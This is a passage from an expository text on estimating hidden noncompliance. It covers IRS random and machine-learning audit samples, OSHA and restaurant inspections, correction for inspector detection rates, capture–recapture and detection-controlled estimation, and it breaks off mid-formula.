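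GAO gives these percentages a margin of error of 0.2 points or less, which looks too small. By the formula above, a simple random sample would need more than 190,000 returns to estimate 28% that precisely, and the IRS audited about 28,000 in the two years, not all of them from business owners. Stratification narrows a margin of error, but hardly by that much. The dollar averages are much less certain, with margins of up to 28%, presumably because a few very large understatements strongly influence them.

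The IRS has to form its strata from what taxpayers report, which may be false. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers a year who reported a loss or no income, about 37% moved into a higher income group after the audit. Such errors make the overall estimate less precise, because a person who hides a large income may be in a stratum where each audited return represents thousands of others. They do not bias the estimate, because the IRS still knows each return's chance of selection.

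Random audits are also slow. Data arrive about three years after taxpayers file, and the IRS published its estimates for 2014–2016 only in October 2022. In its newest estimate, from October 2024, the IRS projected that taxpayers paid 85% of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time, a shortfall of $696 billion. Barry Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency produced this estimate by adjusting the 2014–2016 audit results to 2022 filing patterns. The estimate for 2014–2016 was also 85%. GAO says that the projections for 2020 and 2021 generally assumed unchanged compliance rates, and the 2022 projection seems to do the same, so the steady 85% is not evidence that compliance held up. The IRS planned an update for autumn 2025, but Johnson reported in 2026 that it was still delayed.

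The IRS based its 2014–2016 estimate of employers' payroll tax underreporting on even older audits, from a separate NRP study of employers for tax years 2008 to 2010. Underreporting of all employment taxes totaled $82 billion a year. Self-employment tax accounted for $53 billion of that, and employers for the remaining amount, about $29 billion.

### People who do not answer

Even when an agency selects people at random, some will ignore its letters. The IRS has two ways of dealing with them when it measures errors in the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment that low-income workers claim on their tax returns.

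The estimate of improper payments in the US Treasury's financial report assumes that claimants who do not respond to notices comply about as well as similar claimants who do. The tax-gap estimate instead uses the examiner's decision as the best evidence available. When a claimant ignores repeated notices, the examiner usually disallows the whole credit, so the tax-gap estimate counts all of it as an error.

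Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people who each claimed a $2,000 credit. Examiners disallow 25% of the credits claimed by the 850 who respond, and the other 150 never reply. If the nonrespondents are excluded, the error rate is 25%. If all their claims are counted as errors, it is 0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 100%, or about 36%. If they were all entitled to the full credit, it is about 21%. The audit results are consistent with all three rates. The gap between the highest and lowest always equals the share of people who did not respond, weighted by the amount claimed if claims differ in size.

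In the tax-gap estimates for 2014–2016, net overclaims came to $28 billion a year, or 45% of all EITC claimed. Risler and colleagues list two further differences between the measures. The tax-gap estimate adds income that examiners missed, which usually reduces the credit due. It also includes false claims that the IRS stopped before paying, whereas the improper-payment estimate subtracts them. All three differences normally make the tax-gap figure higher.

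The truth about silent claimants probably lies between these two assumptions. Some of them probably know that their claim is wrong, which makes the first assumption too generous. Others have moved house or cannot find a child's school records, and may be fully entitled. An agency could narrow the range by drawing a random subsample of those who did not answer and trying much harder to reach them.

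### Random draws from a high-risk list

OSHA has also used lotteries, but only within a group it had already targeted. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, by Johnson, Levine and Toffel, describes a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its primary list, software randomly selected which ones to inspect. An office that finished its primary list did the same with its secondary list.

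These draws could give an unbiased estimate of the violation rate for workplaces on the lists, but not for American workplaces in general. Workplaces on neither list had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for that. Workplaces on the primary list also had a much higher rate of injuries serious enough to cause time off, restricted work or a transfer. From 2001 to 2010, they averaged 12.8 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector.

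OSHA never inspected some of the workplaces that the software picked. In the sample that Johnson and colleagues analysed, it had completed inspections at 73% of the selected workplaces by the end of the following year and at 78% after four years. If offices skipped workplaces for reasons unrelated to safety, this only shrinks the sample, but if they put off the awkward ones, they reintroduced selection bias after the random draw.

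### The IRS's machine-learning sample

The IRS has cut its random audits since tax year 2016 and attributes the cut to declining resources. According to GAO, it randomly audited about 14,200 returns for 2015, 3,400 for 2016 and 4,000 for each of the next two years. The 2016 sample covered only returns with certain tax credits.

For tax year 2019, the IRS audited 8,000 returns, half from its traditional random sample and half from a new design that uses machine-learning models to score each return for its risk of noncompliance and the likely change in tax. The new design has two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, the IRS groups returns by how much information they might give the models about new or recently unseen kinds of noncompliance, then draws at random within each group. For the second, of 2,500, it sorts the remaining returns by the likelihood of a large tax change and selects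 from those with a greater likelihood.

GAO says that every return has a chance of selection in the first sample. It does not say this about the second, and if the IRS simply takes the highest-scoring returns there, most returns have no chance of selection. An unbiased national estimate would then rest on the 1,500 returns in the first sample. For a share near 50%, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the old samples of 14,000.

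The loss of precision is worse for small groups. The National Research Program (NRP) used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), but the new design has produced fewer than 500. With a simple random sample of 500, the estimated share of claims that contain an error has a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points. Federal guidelines from 2018 set a margin of 3 points or better for estimates of improper payments, which would take up to about 1,070 returns. Later guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

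GAO's main complaint about the new design was incomplete documentation. The IRS's finalized technical documents had too little detail for an analyst to run the models independently. GAO also found that the IRS had no plan for evaluating the new design, although it had dropped the traditional sample after tax year 2019, before completing the audits needed for a comparison. By August 2025 the IRS had finished most of the missing documentation, and GAO had closed three of its six recommendations. Two more remain partly open. The IRS wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024 but was still developing one part of it, and in May 2025 its officials said work on a process for validating the models was on hold. The last recommendation, to explain the causes of noncompliance that audits miss, is still open.

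The factors GAO names for the evaluation include how many audits end with no change in tax and how large the changes are. These are good tests of targeting, but a sample could do well on both and still give a worse estimate of the tax gap. GAO does not mention this weakness in the plan, and the IRS also needs to compare the margins of error to address it.

IRS officials hope to make up for the smaller samples by adding data from ordinary audits. Erard proposed something similar in 2002, using a selection model of the same general type as the Polish one. He applied the method, which he had developed with Jonathan Feinstein, to 4,193 estate tax returns filed in 1992, of which the IRS had audited 1,374. The model predicted what examiners would have found on the unaudited returns and estimated net underreporting at $1.5 billion. Such a model needs assumptions about why staff chose some returns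 over others with the same recorded features. A random sample is the obvious way to check those assumptions, so it is safer to use ordinary audits to supplement random audits than to replace them.

### Targeting and estimating with the same audits

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure noncompliance. They proposed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling. Some of the researchers work at the IRS.

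A model first predicts how much additional tax an audit of each return would bring in. The method converts the predictions into scores, groups returns with similar scores and divides the audits among the groups in proportion to their average scores. It then picks returns at random within each group. Suppose there are 600 audits and three groups of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 returns, with average scores of 1, 3 and 6. The groups get about 60, 180 and 360 audits, so a return's chance of an audit is 1%, 6% or 36%. Because the agency knows these chances, it can weight the results and estimate the total across all returns without bias. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour the highest predictions, and another guarantees each group a minimum chance.

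Henderson and colleagues tested the method on NRP audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each year a computer program selected 600 returns from more than 10,000, using up to 500 items of information on each. It received the results a year late, so it selected at random for the first two years. The researchers ran every method 20 times, each time on a different 80% of the data.

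| How the program chose audits and estimated the average | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only; estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits; estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits; estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
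| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

(Bias and spread are percentages of the true average tax change. The spread is a standard deviation. An audit with a change below $200 counts as no change.)

All the methods that target returns found more than three times as much tax as random audits did, and the differences among them are too small to rank them. Their estimates differ much more. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave an estimate of the average that was off by 16%, even with a model trained on two years of random audits. Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all of that bias, as expected from the theory.

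Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates vary widely from run to run. Even with the steadier setting, their spread is 1.7 times that of random audits, so an agency would need about 2.8 times as many audits for the same precision. The second method in the table is biased, but it has the smallest typical error in a single run when bias and spread are combined, at about 10%, compared with 15% for random audits and 25% or more for Adaptive Bin Sampling. It would therefore be the better choice if only the accuracy of one estimate from 600 audits mattered.

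Henderson and colleagues reasonably reject the model-based estimate because public agencies need a guarantee against bias. More audits reduce the spread of the estimates but not necessarily their bias, and outside a simulation nobody can tell how large the bias is without a random sample. Still, their results suggest that combining a model with random selection would work best, and they name this as a direction for further research. Their test treats the average that NRP examiners recorded as the true average, so none of the methods in the table measures income that the examiners missed.

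### The burden on compliant people

Random audits burden honest taxpayers in order to collect statistics. In the simulation, 53% of random audits led to no change in tax, compared with 38% under Adaptive Bin Sampling tuned to favor revenue. With 600 audits a year, that is about 319 audits with no change instead of 226. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such audits can seem unfair and reduce later compliance.

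The objection is a good reason to keep samples no larger than their purpose requires and to accept simple returns without contacting the taxpayer, as the NRP does. But the 14,000 random audits a year equalled only about 2% of the ordinary audits that Erard reported. Targeted audits also fall on honest people, since more than a third of those in the simulation found nothing.

Random audits also improve targeted ones, so their low yield is a weaker objection than it looks. The IRS builds the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits from NRP results, not from the ordinary audits themselves. A formula built only on targeted audits would be subject to the feedback described in the previous section.

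### Firms missing from the register

An agency can randomly select inspection targets only from a list, and the worst violators may not be on it. The IRS's National Research Program (NRP) samples filed returns, so it cannot select people who don't file. The IRS estimates the tax lost to non-filers separately, at $39 billion a year for 2014–2016. It has found no reliable way to estimate the loss from corporations that don't file, and it leaves out income from illegal activities.

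Even a few firms missing from the register can make a random audit's estimate wrong. Suppose a perfect random audit finds that 4.8% of registered firms violate a rule, but 5% of all firms are unregistered and all of those violate it. The true prevalence is 0.95 × 4.8% + 5%, or about 9.6%, twice the measured rate. Auditing more firms from the same register would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The agency needs a second way of finding firms, such as walking along randomly chosen streets and checking each business against the register.

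### Announced inspections

Advance notice matters less in income tax than in most other fields, because the taxpayer has already filed the return when the audit letter arrives. The taxpayer can still fail to produce a receipt or refuse to answer questions, but cannot change what was reported. With a week's notice, a restaurant can clean its kitchen and a building firm can register its workers before the inspector arrives.

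If 30% of restaurants normally break a hygiene rule and half of those fix the problem before an announced visit, inspections of a random sample will find violations in 15%. The other violations were absent that day, so the inspectors missed nothing. Weighting the data or training inspectors better will not recover the other 15%, because the visits measure conduct under notice, while the public wants to know about conduct on an ordinary day. OSHA avoided this problem in its programme for high-injury workplaces by not telling employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced.

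Where the law requires advance notice, an agency can still measure the effect of that notice if it gets permission to inspect some restaurants unannounced. It would draw a random sample of restaurants, randomly choose which of them to warn, and compare the two groups. If inspectors record violations at 15% of the warned restaurants and 30% of the others, the agency can attribute the difference to the warning, apart from chance variation.

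## How much inspectors miss, and how that is found out

A pandemic policy in Maricopa County, Arizona, unintentionally allowed a rough comparison between kitchens that were warned of inspections and kitchens that were not. Inspectors kept making unannounced visits to most places that serve food, but from 20 May 2020 they inspected kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and assisted living facilities by video call, which they had to book with the person in charge. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, used the switch to separate violations that inspectors missed from changes in how the kitchens were run.

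### Inspections by video call

Makofske used inspections from 2018 to 2022 to compare 619 establishments that moved to video inspections with 13,660 that kept getting in-person inspections. Violation counts in the two groups had followed nearly the same trend before the switch, so the second group is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in the first without it.

Inspectors can miss a violation on video because the kitchen fixes it before the call or because the camera does not show it. To isolate the first cause, Makofske counted five violations that inspectors test for both in person and on video, such as food kept too warm. On video, the person in charge had to put a thermometer in the food and dip a test strip in the cleaning solution while the inspector watched, so the inspector would detect any violation that was still there. Before the switch to video, inspectors found 0.269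 of these violations per inspection. They found 53% fewer on video, and the difference disappeared once unannounced visits resumed.

The county hoped that staff would learn from taking the measurements themselves. Such learning cannot explain much of the drop, because the drop was almost as large at a kitchen's first video inspection as in video inspections generally. Kitchens also seem to have known they would do well. Each decides before an inspection starts whether to receive a public grade, and the share that agreed to be graded rose from 80% to about 85%.

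Inspectors found 39% fewer violations of all kinds by video than on their earlier unannounced visits. When they first came back unannounced, they found 25% more than before the switch to video. They could again detect violations as well as before, but the kitchens presumably still expected a booked call, so Makofske attributes the increase to kitchens making less effort to comply during the video period. If kitchens were already that lax during the video inspections, those inspections recorded about half of the violations that unannounced visits would have found (61 compared with 125, for every 100 found before the switch).

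The 25% is less certain than the 53%. Many of the extra violations were minor, since a count weighted by severity rose by only 14.5%. Nursing home kitchens may also have got worse for other reasons, such as a staff shortage. Makofske's best evidence against this is that the weighted count was close to its old level by the second unannounced visit, but a bad result at the first would have prompted some kitchens to clean up.

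Polluters, or the governments that oversee them, may respond to a known schedule too. Makofske describes research by Zou on air-quality monitors that, under US rules, need to run only every sixth day. Satellite measurements near these monitors showed 1.6% less pollution on the days they ran than on other days. The gap is small, but researchers could measure it directly because the satellites also covered the days without monitoring.

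### A longer checklist in Florida

Advance notice of an inspection changes what violations there are to find. Inspectors can miss violations even on unannounced visits, and a change of equipment in Florida gives some idea of how many they miss.

Florida's restaurant inspectors used to mark violations on a two-page paper form with 55 categories. In November 2003 the state began introducing handheld computers that listed about 1,000 specific violations within those categories, such as setting tables in advance with unwrapped silverware. *Inspection technology, detection, and compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that the devices led to 11% more detected violations.

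To attribute the increase to detection, they had to rule out a change in the restaurants. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013), their working paper, does so with an argument about timing. A restaurant decides how thoroughly to clean before the inspector arrives, and it did not expect the new device. Its kitchen should therefore have been in about the same state at the first inspection with a device as at the last one on paper, so any jump in violations between the two must come from the inspector. Most inspectors in a district started using the devices on the same day, between 8 January and 11 March 2004, and they did not favour restaurants with bad records. The working paper put the jump at 16%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the data and method, but both versions found an increase.

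An increase of 11% gives the ratio between two detection rates, but not the rates themselves. Inspectors with devices cannot have found more than 100% of violations, so inspectors with paper forms found at most 1/1.11, or about 90%. They could have found far fewer, since a rise from 45% to 50% is also an increase of 11%, as is a rise from 9% to 10%.

Jin and Lee also count a violation as undetected whether the inspector overlooks it or sees it and doesn't write it down. Some of the increase may therefore come from inspectors who had noticed unwrapped silverware before but hadn't recorded it.

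### Familiar inspectors and the order of visits

The result of an inspection also depends on which inspector comes. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee 2014), a companion study of Florida restaurants, found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a returning inspector on a second visit. The version published in 2018 reports a gap of 27% in the raw data. Reported violations fell by only 0.7% to 1.9% with each further visit by the same inspector.

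Jin and Lee think it unlikely that bribery or friendship explains why new inspectors report more violations. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so a friendly inspector had little to offer. They give two other reasons: inspectors notice more in an unfamiliar kitchen, and restaurants learn what their usual inspector cares about. If she always checks the refrigerator and seldom looks at the sinks, the refrigerator will be cold but the sinks may be dirty, and a successor who cares about sinks will find more to report.

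Under either explanation, if the restaurant did not know that a new inspector was coming, its kitchen was in the same condition whichever inspector came. The returning inspector would then have found at most 85% to 89% of the violations. When an agency starts rotating its inspectors, recorded violations should therefore rise even if compliance does not change.

Even the same inspector is not consistent from one visit to the next. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations when the previous place they inspected had poor or worsening compliance. The previous inspection does not change conditions in the next kitchen, so the difference must come from the inspector, unless neighbouring restaurants share a problem such as mice in the building.

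This result shows that inspections are inconsistent, but not which visits were accurate. An inspector who has just left a dirty kitchen may notice real violations that she would otherwise have missed, or she may judge borderline cases more harshly. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) takes the first view. It reports that simple schedule changes could expose hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year in the United States and help Americans avoid 19 million foodborne illnesses. If the 19 million is an annual figure, it is hard to believe. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 48 million Americans a year fall ill from food, so the schedule changes would have to prevent about 40% of all cases, a total that includes illnesses from food prepared at home.

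### Correcting for known error rates

These comparisons show how one kind of inspection differs from another. To estimate prevalence from a recorded rate, an agency needs the detection rate itself and the false positive rate. If it knows both and has inspected a random sample, the correction is simple.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It is the first section's formula for q in different notation, because in a random sample q equals the prevalence p apart from chance variation. Let s be the share of compliant firms that inspectors correctly clear, so that s = 1 − f. (In medicine, d is called sensitivity and s specificity.) Replacing f with 1 − s gives

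p = (R + s − 1) / (d + s − 1).

Suppose inspectors record violations at 20% of firms, catch half of all violators and clear 98% of compliant firms. Then the true violation rate, p, is 0.18/0.48, or 37.5%. If they record violations at 2% of firms instead, p is 0/0.48, or zero. Inspectors who wrongly cite 2% of compliant firms would report a 2% violation rate even if every firm complied, so every recorded violation could be false.

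The table gives the corrected prevalence for other values, with d at 50% throughout.

| Recorded rate | s = 100% | s = 99% | s = 98% | s = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% | below 0 |

Whether inspectors clear 97% or 99% of compliant firms makes little difference to the estimated prevalence when the recorded rate is 20%. When the recorded rate is 3%, the estimate is zero at 97% and 4.1% at 99%. The impossible value in the last cell means that the inputs are inconsistent, because inspectors who wrongly cited 3% of compliant firms would be expected to produce a recorded rate above 2%. Either s is higher than assumed or the sample has unusually few recorded violations by chance.

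For common violations, the uncertainty about d matters most. With R at 20% and s at 98%, a detection rate of 40% implies a prevalence of 47%, and a detection rate of 60% implies 31%. The correction also increases sampling error, because it divides the error in R by d + s − 1. For a random sample of 1,000 firms with a recorded rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points before the correction and 5.2 points after it, even if d is known to be exactly 50% and s exactly 98%. If d + s equals 1, inspectors cite compliant firms at the same rate as violators, and their records can't be used to estimate prevalence.

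Finding d and s is the difficult part. An agency can send its inspectors to sites where it already knows which violations exist, because it planted them or had a team of specialists examine the site for a week. In income tax, third-party documents can reveal some of what examiners missed, and the IRS used them this way in a study of 1976 returns. Error rates measured in these ways apply only to similar inspections, so Maricopa County could not have used a detection rate from unannounced visits to correct the results of its video calls.

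To measure an s near 98% to within half a point, an agency would have to send inspectors to about 3,000 firms that it knew to be compliant. When violations are rare, it takes less work to check the recorded ones. If inspectors record 200 violations in 10,000 inspections, a second, more careful examination of those 200 can remove most of the false ones, and the agency can then divide the confirmed rate by d. The second examination has to happen quickly, because a firm that has since corrected the problem will look as if inspectors had accused it falsely.

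### Two inspectors at the same site

An agency can also estimate the detection rate by having two inspectors examine the same site independently and comparing the violations they list, even if it doesn't know which violations actually exist there.

Suppose the first inspector finds 60 violations, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second inspector found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that she detects half of what is there. If her 50 violations are half of the total, the total is 100. By the same reasoning, the first inspector found 30 of the second one's 50, so he detects 60%. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different violations, and both missed the remaining 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ violations on the two lists and m on both,

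N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Ecologists developed this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers use it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have reviewed it.

The calculation assumes that the second inspector is as likely to find a violation the first inspector missed as one the first inspector found. This assumption usually fails because some violations are harder to find than others. Suppose a site has 100 obvious violations, such as blocked fire exits, and 100 obscure ones, such as false entries in a training log. Each inspector independently finds 80% of the obvious violations and 20% of the obscure ones, so each finds 100 in total. Their lists share 64 obvious violations and 4 obscure ones. The formula then gives 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, although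 the true number is 200.

The estimate is too low because a violation on the first list is probably an obvious one. The second inspector will find most of those, so her detection rate looks higher than it is. If neither inspector can find the obscure violations at all, the formula estimates only the number of obvious ones. An agency could split the violations into types and apply the formula to each, but that helps only with differences in difficulty that the agency knows about.

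Other failures of independence can push the estimate either way. If the second inspector has seen the first one's notes, the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. The estimate is too high if the inspectors specialise in different things, such as refrigeration and paperwork, because their lists then overlap too little. It is also too high if the kitchen fixes violations between the two visits, or if the inspectors record false violations, which two inspectors seldom share. Both inspectors should therefore have the same training, come on the same day and not talk to each other. If the main remaining problem is that some violations are harder to find than others, the agency can treat the estimate as a minimum.

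### Counts without matched records

Sometimes an agency knows how many violations each inspector found but not which ones. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, showed that two sets of counts can be enough to estimate the defect rate if the inspectors have examined many items. They had factory products in mind, such as items that two cameras scan for defects without recording where each defect is.

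Neither one inspector's counts nor a recorded violation rate is enough on its own to estimate the detection rate. A second inspector's counts add the *covariance*, which measures how far the two counts rise and fall together from item to item. The counts move together when both inspectors find nearly everything and are only weakly related when both miss a great deal.

Gadrich and Katriel assume that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Each inspector's count is the number of defects that only he or she found plus the number that both found. Only the second part is common to the two counts, so the covariance equals the variance of the number found by both. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. The covariance therefore estimates the average number of joint detections,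 which is the quantity missing from the records, and it can take the place of m in the capture–recapture formula:

defects per item = (first average × second average) / covariance.

If the first inspector finds an average of 6 defects per item, the second finds 5, and the covariance of their counts is 3, then items have an average of 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 defects. The first inspector's detection rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the second's is 3/6, or 50%, as in the example with matched lists.

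Estimates are less precise without matched records. Gadrich and Katriel considered 200 items with an average of 10 defects each and inspectors who detect 40% and 70% of them. The standard deviation of the estimated average is 1.6 with the simple formula and 0.9 with a more elaborate version that uses the full distribution of the counts. With matched records it would be about 0.3 (the paper reports 0.2, but its formula gives 0.29), so even the elaborate version would need about ten times as many items to be as precise.

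The Poisson assumption is a more serious obstacle outside the factory because it requires every item to have the same underlying defect rate. That may be true of a stable production line, but it is not true of restaurants. Suppose half of a city's restaurants average 5 violations and the other half average 15. Both inspectors will report more at the dirtier restaurants, so their counts will rise and fall together mainly because the restaurants differ. With detection rates of 60% and 50%, the covariance would be 10.5 instead of 3. The formula would then estimate an average of 2.9 violations per restaurant, less than either inspector's own average count. An agency that can send two inspectors to each site would do better to have them record what they found and where.

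Few agencies can afford to send two inspectors to every site. The next section describes a method that instead compares the findings of inspectors who visited different sites.

### When a change in detection looks like a change in conduct

If inspectors make no false accusations, the recorded rate is the detection rate times the true rate among inspected firms. A comparison of two recorded rates therefore mixes two ratios:

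R₂ / R₁ = (d₂ / d₁) × (q₂ / q₁).

Reading a change in R as a change in conduct assumes that d₂/d₁ equals 1. In Florida it was about 1.11 when the handheld devices arrived, so an official who compared the figures before and after would have concluded that restaurants had become 11% worse. They may have become cleaner afterwards. In the working paper, each earlier inspection with a device reduced detected violations by 3% to 5.1%. Jin and Lee treat this as the most that compliance can have improved, because inspectors who expect a cleaner kitchen may also look less hard. They also estimated that permanent use of the devices would reduce the chance of a restaurant-related outbreak in a county in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 7.6%. Outbreak figures are a useful check on a trend in violations because they do not come from inspectors' checklists.

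Pollution control allows a similar check because instruments can measure what comes out of a chimney. Makofske cites an experiment by Duflo and colleagues that doubled the number of inspections at some Indian factories. Inspectors cited those factories more often, so a count of citations would have suggested that they had got worse, but their average emissions did not change.

Comparisons between groups can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose 15% of restaurants in the north of a city and 20% in the south violate a rule, and inspectors catch 60% of violators in the north and 40% in the south. The recorded rates are 9% and 8%, so the north looks worse even though its true rate is lower. This can easily happen where each inspector has a fixed territory, because differences in how many violations inspectors catch then appear in the records as differences between neighbourhoods.

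False positives tend to make real differences in violation rates look smaller, especially when violations are rare. If 1% of firms in one industry and 3% in another are violators, and inspectors in both catch half of the violators and wrongly cite 2% of the compliant firms, the recorded rates are about 2.5% and 3.4%. The second industry's rate then appears to be only 1.4 times the first's, although it is actually three times as high.

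Totals are even easier to misread than rates, because they also depend on how many inspections an agency carries out. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS collected $6.5 billion from audits in fiscal year 2025, down from $10 billion the year before. This drop doesn't show that evasion fell, because the number of employees in auditing and collections had also fallen, by almost 10,000 since fiscal 2024, to 17,517 in January 2026. A Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, adds that the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024.

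Audit revenue is the product of four factors: the number of audits, the average unpaid tax on the audited returns, the share of that tax that examiners find, and the share of the tax found that the IRS collects. Only the average unpaid tax reflects compliance, and it also depends on whom the IRS audits. That mix changed in 2025, when the IRS started 17% more audits of large corporations, 30% fewer of partnerships and 26% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, according to CBS News.

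Total audit revenue is a poor measure of taxpayers' compliance. According to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, it rose by 41% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, then fell by 35% the following year. Evasion is very unlikely to have changed that much. Because audits can take years, revenue also reflects cases that examiners opened long before, and some of the decline may reverse as more of those cases close.

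Total federal tax payments grew by 4.2% to $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, but that doesn't show that people became more honest either, since payments grow with incomes and prices even if compliance stays the same. If taxpayers respond to weaker enforcement as the kitchens in Maricopa County did, compliance will get worse while audits find less. Random audits of 2025 returns could test this, but at the IRS's usual pace the results would not be available until about 2029.

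## Detection-controlled estimation

If an agency assigns sites to its inspectors at random, each inspector should meet about the same share of violators. Any large and lasting difference between two inspectors' recorded violation rates must then come from the inspectors. *Detection-controlled estimation* (DCE) uses such differences to estimate what inspectors missed. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed it in his doctoral thesis, *Detection controlled estimation* (1987), and later researchers have built on his article of the same title (Feinstein 1990).

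### Two equations

Detection-controlled estimation has one equation for whether a firm violates a rule and another for whether the inspector finds the violation. In the simplest version, which Feinstein calls "all or none", the inspector either finds the violation or misses it completely.

The first equation gives each firm a violation score, x₁β₁ + ε₁. x₁ is a list of recorded facts that may affect the firm's conduct, such as its size and industry, and β₁ contains a weight for each fact. The term x₁β₁ is the sum of the facts multiplied by their weights, plus a constant. The error term ε₁ has the same role as in the Polish selection model, and DCE treats it as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

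A firm violates the rule if its score is above zero. The probability of this is Φ(x₁β₁), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below z. Φ(z) is about 16% for z = −1, 50% for z = 0 and 84% for z = 1.

The second equation gives a detection score, x₂β₂ + ε₂, where x₂ contains variables that may affect whether an inspector finds a violation, such as the inspector's experience or identity. If a violation exists, the inspector finds it with probability Φ(x₂β₂).

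Suppose the two error terms are independent and inspectors accuse nobody falsely. Then

P(recorded violation) = Φ(x₁β₁) × Φ(x₂β₂)

P(clean record) = 1 − Φ(x₁β₁) × Φ(x₂β₂).

This is the first section's formula with no false positives, except that each firm has its own probability of violating and each inspector has a separate probability of detecting a violation. If a firm's violation score is 0 before the error term and its inspector's detection score is 0.84, the firm violates with probability 50%, and the inspector detects a violation, if there is one, with probability 80%. The chance of a recorded violation is therefore 40%. The chance of a clean record is 60%, made up of a 50% chance that the firm complied and a 10% chance that the inspector missed a violation, so one in six such clean records belongs to a violator.

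To find the weights, a computer tries different values of β₁ and β₂ and calculates how probable each set makes the actual inspection records. This probability is the *likelihood*. Its logarithm is

ln L = Σ ln[Φ(x₁β₁)Φ(x₂β₂)] + Σ ln[1 − Φ(x₁β₁)Φ(x₂β₂)],

where the first sum covers inspections with a recorded violation and the second covers those with a clean record. The computer keeps the weights that make ln L largest. The average of Φ(x₁β₁) across firms is then the estimated prevalence, and the average of Φ(x₂β₂) is the estimated detection rate.

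### Three examiners

Both sums contain only the product of the two probabilities. To see why this matters, suppose a tax office randomly assigns returns to three examiners, and each audits so many that chance hardly affects the results. The first finds violations on 30% of returns, the second on 20% and the third on 10%.

Because the returns are alike on average, the first examiner must be three times as good at finding violations as the third. The prevalence must also be at least 30%, since the first examiner found that many. But the results are consistent with any prevalence from 30% to 100%:

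| Share of violations the best examiner finds | Share the other two find | Prevalence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% and 33% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 50% and 25% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 40% and 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 20% and 10% | 100% | 5.0 |

(The multiplier is the prevalence divided by the average recorded rate of 20%, with equal caseloads.)

Every row predicts recorded rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, so all the rows have the same likelihood, and more audits would not help to choose between them. Choosing requires knowing, or assuming, how much noncompliance the best examiner misses.

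Chance adds a further problem when caseloads are small. Suppose 43 equally good examiners audit 15 returns each, and every return has a 50% chance of a recorded violation. The luckiest examiner will probably record violations on 11 or 12 of the 15. An analyst who assumed that this examiner detected every violation would estimate a multiplier of about 1.5 from luck alone.

### Finding part of what is hidden

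Tax examiners often find some of the income a person has hidden and miss the rest. In his 1991 study, Feinstein therefore replaced the yes-or-no outcomes with amounts:

hidden amount = x₁β₁ + ε₁, or zero if this is negative

fraction found = x₂β₂ + ε₂, or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one.

The model also estimates the standard deviation of each error term. An examiner with a detection score of 0.3 finds 30% of the hidden amount, and one with a score of 1.5 finds all of it.

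Suppose an examiner finds $500. The taxpayer may have hidden exactly $500, or $1,000 of which the examiner found half, or $2,000 of which the examiner found a quarter. The likelihood adds up all these possibilities. Let f(y) be the probability density of hiding y dollars, g(s) the density of finding the fraction s, and h the probability of finding everything. The likelihood of a finding of A dollars is

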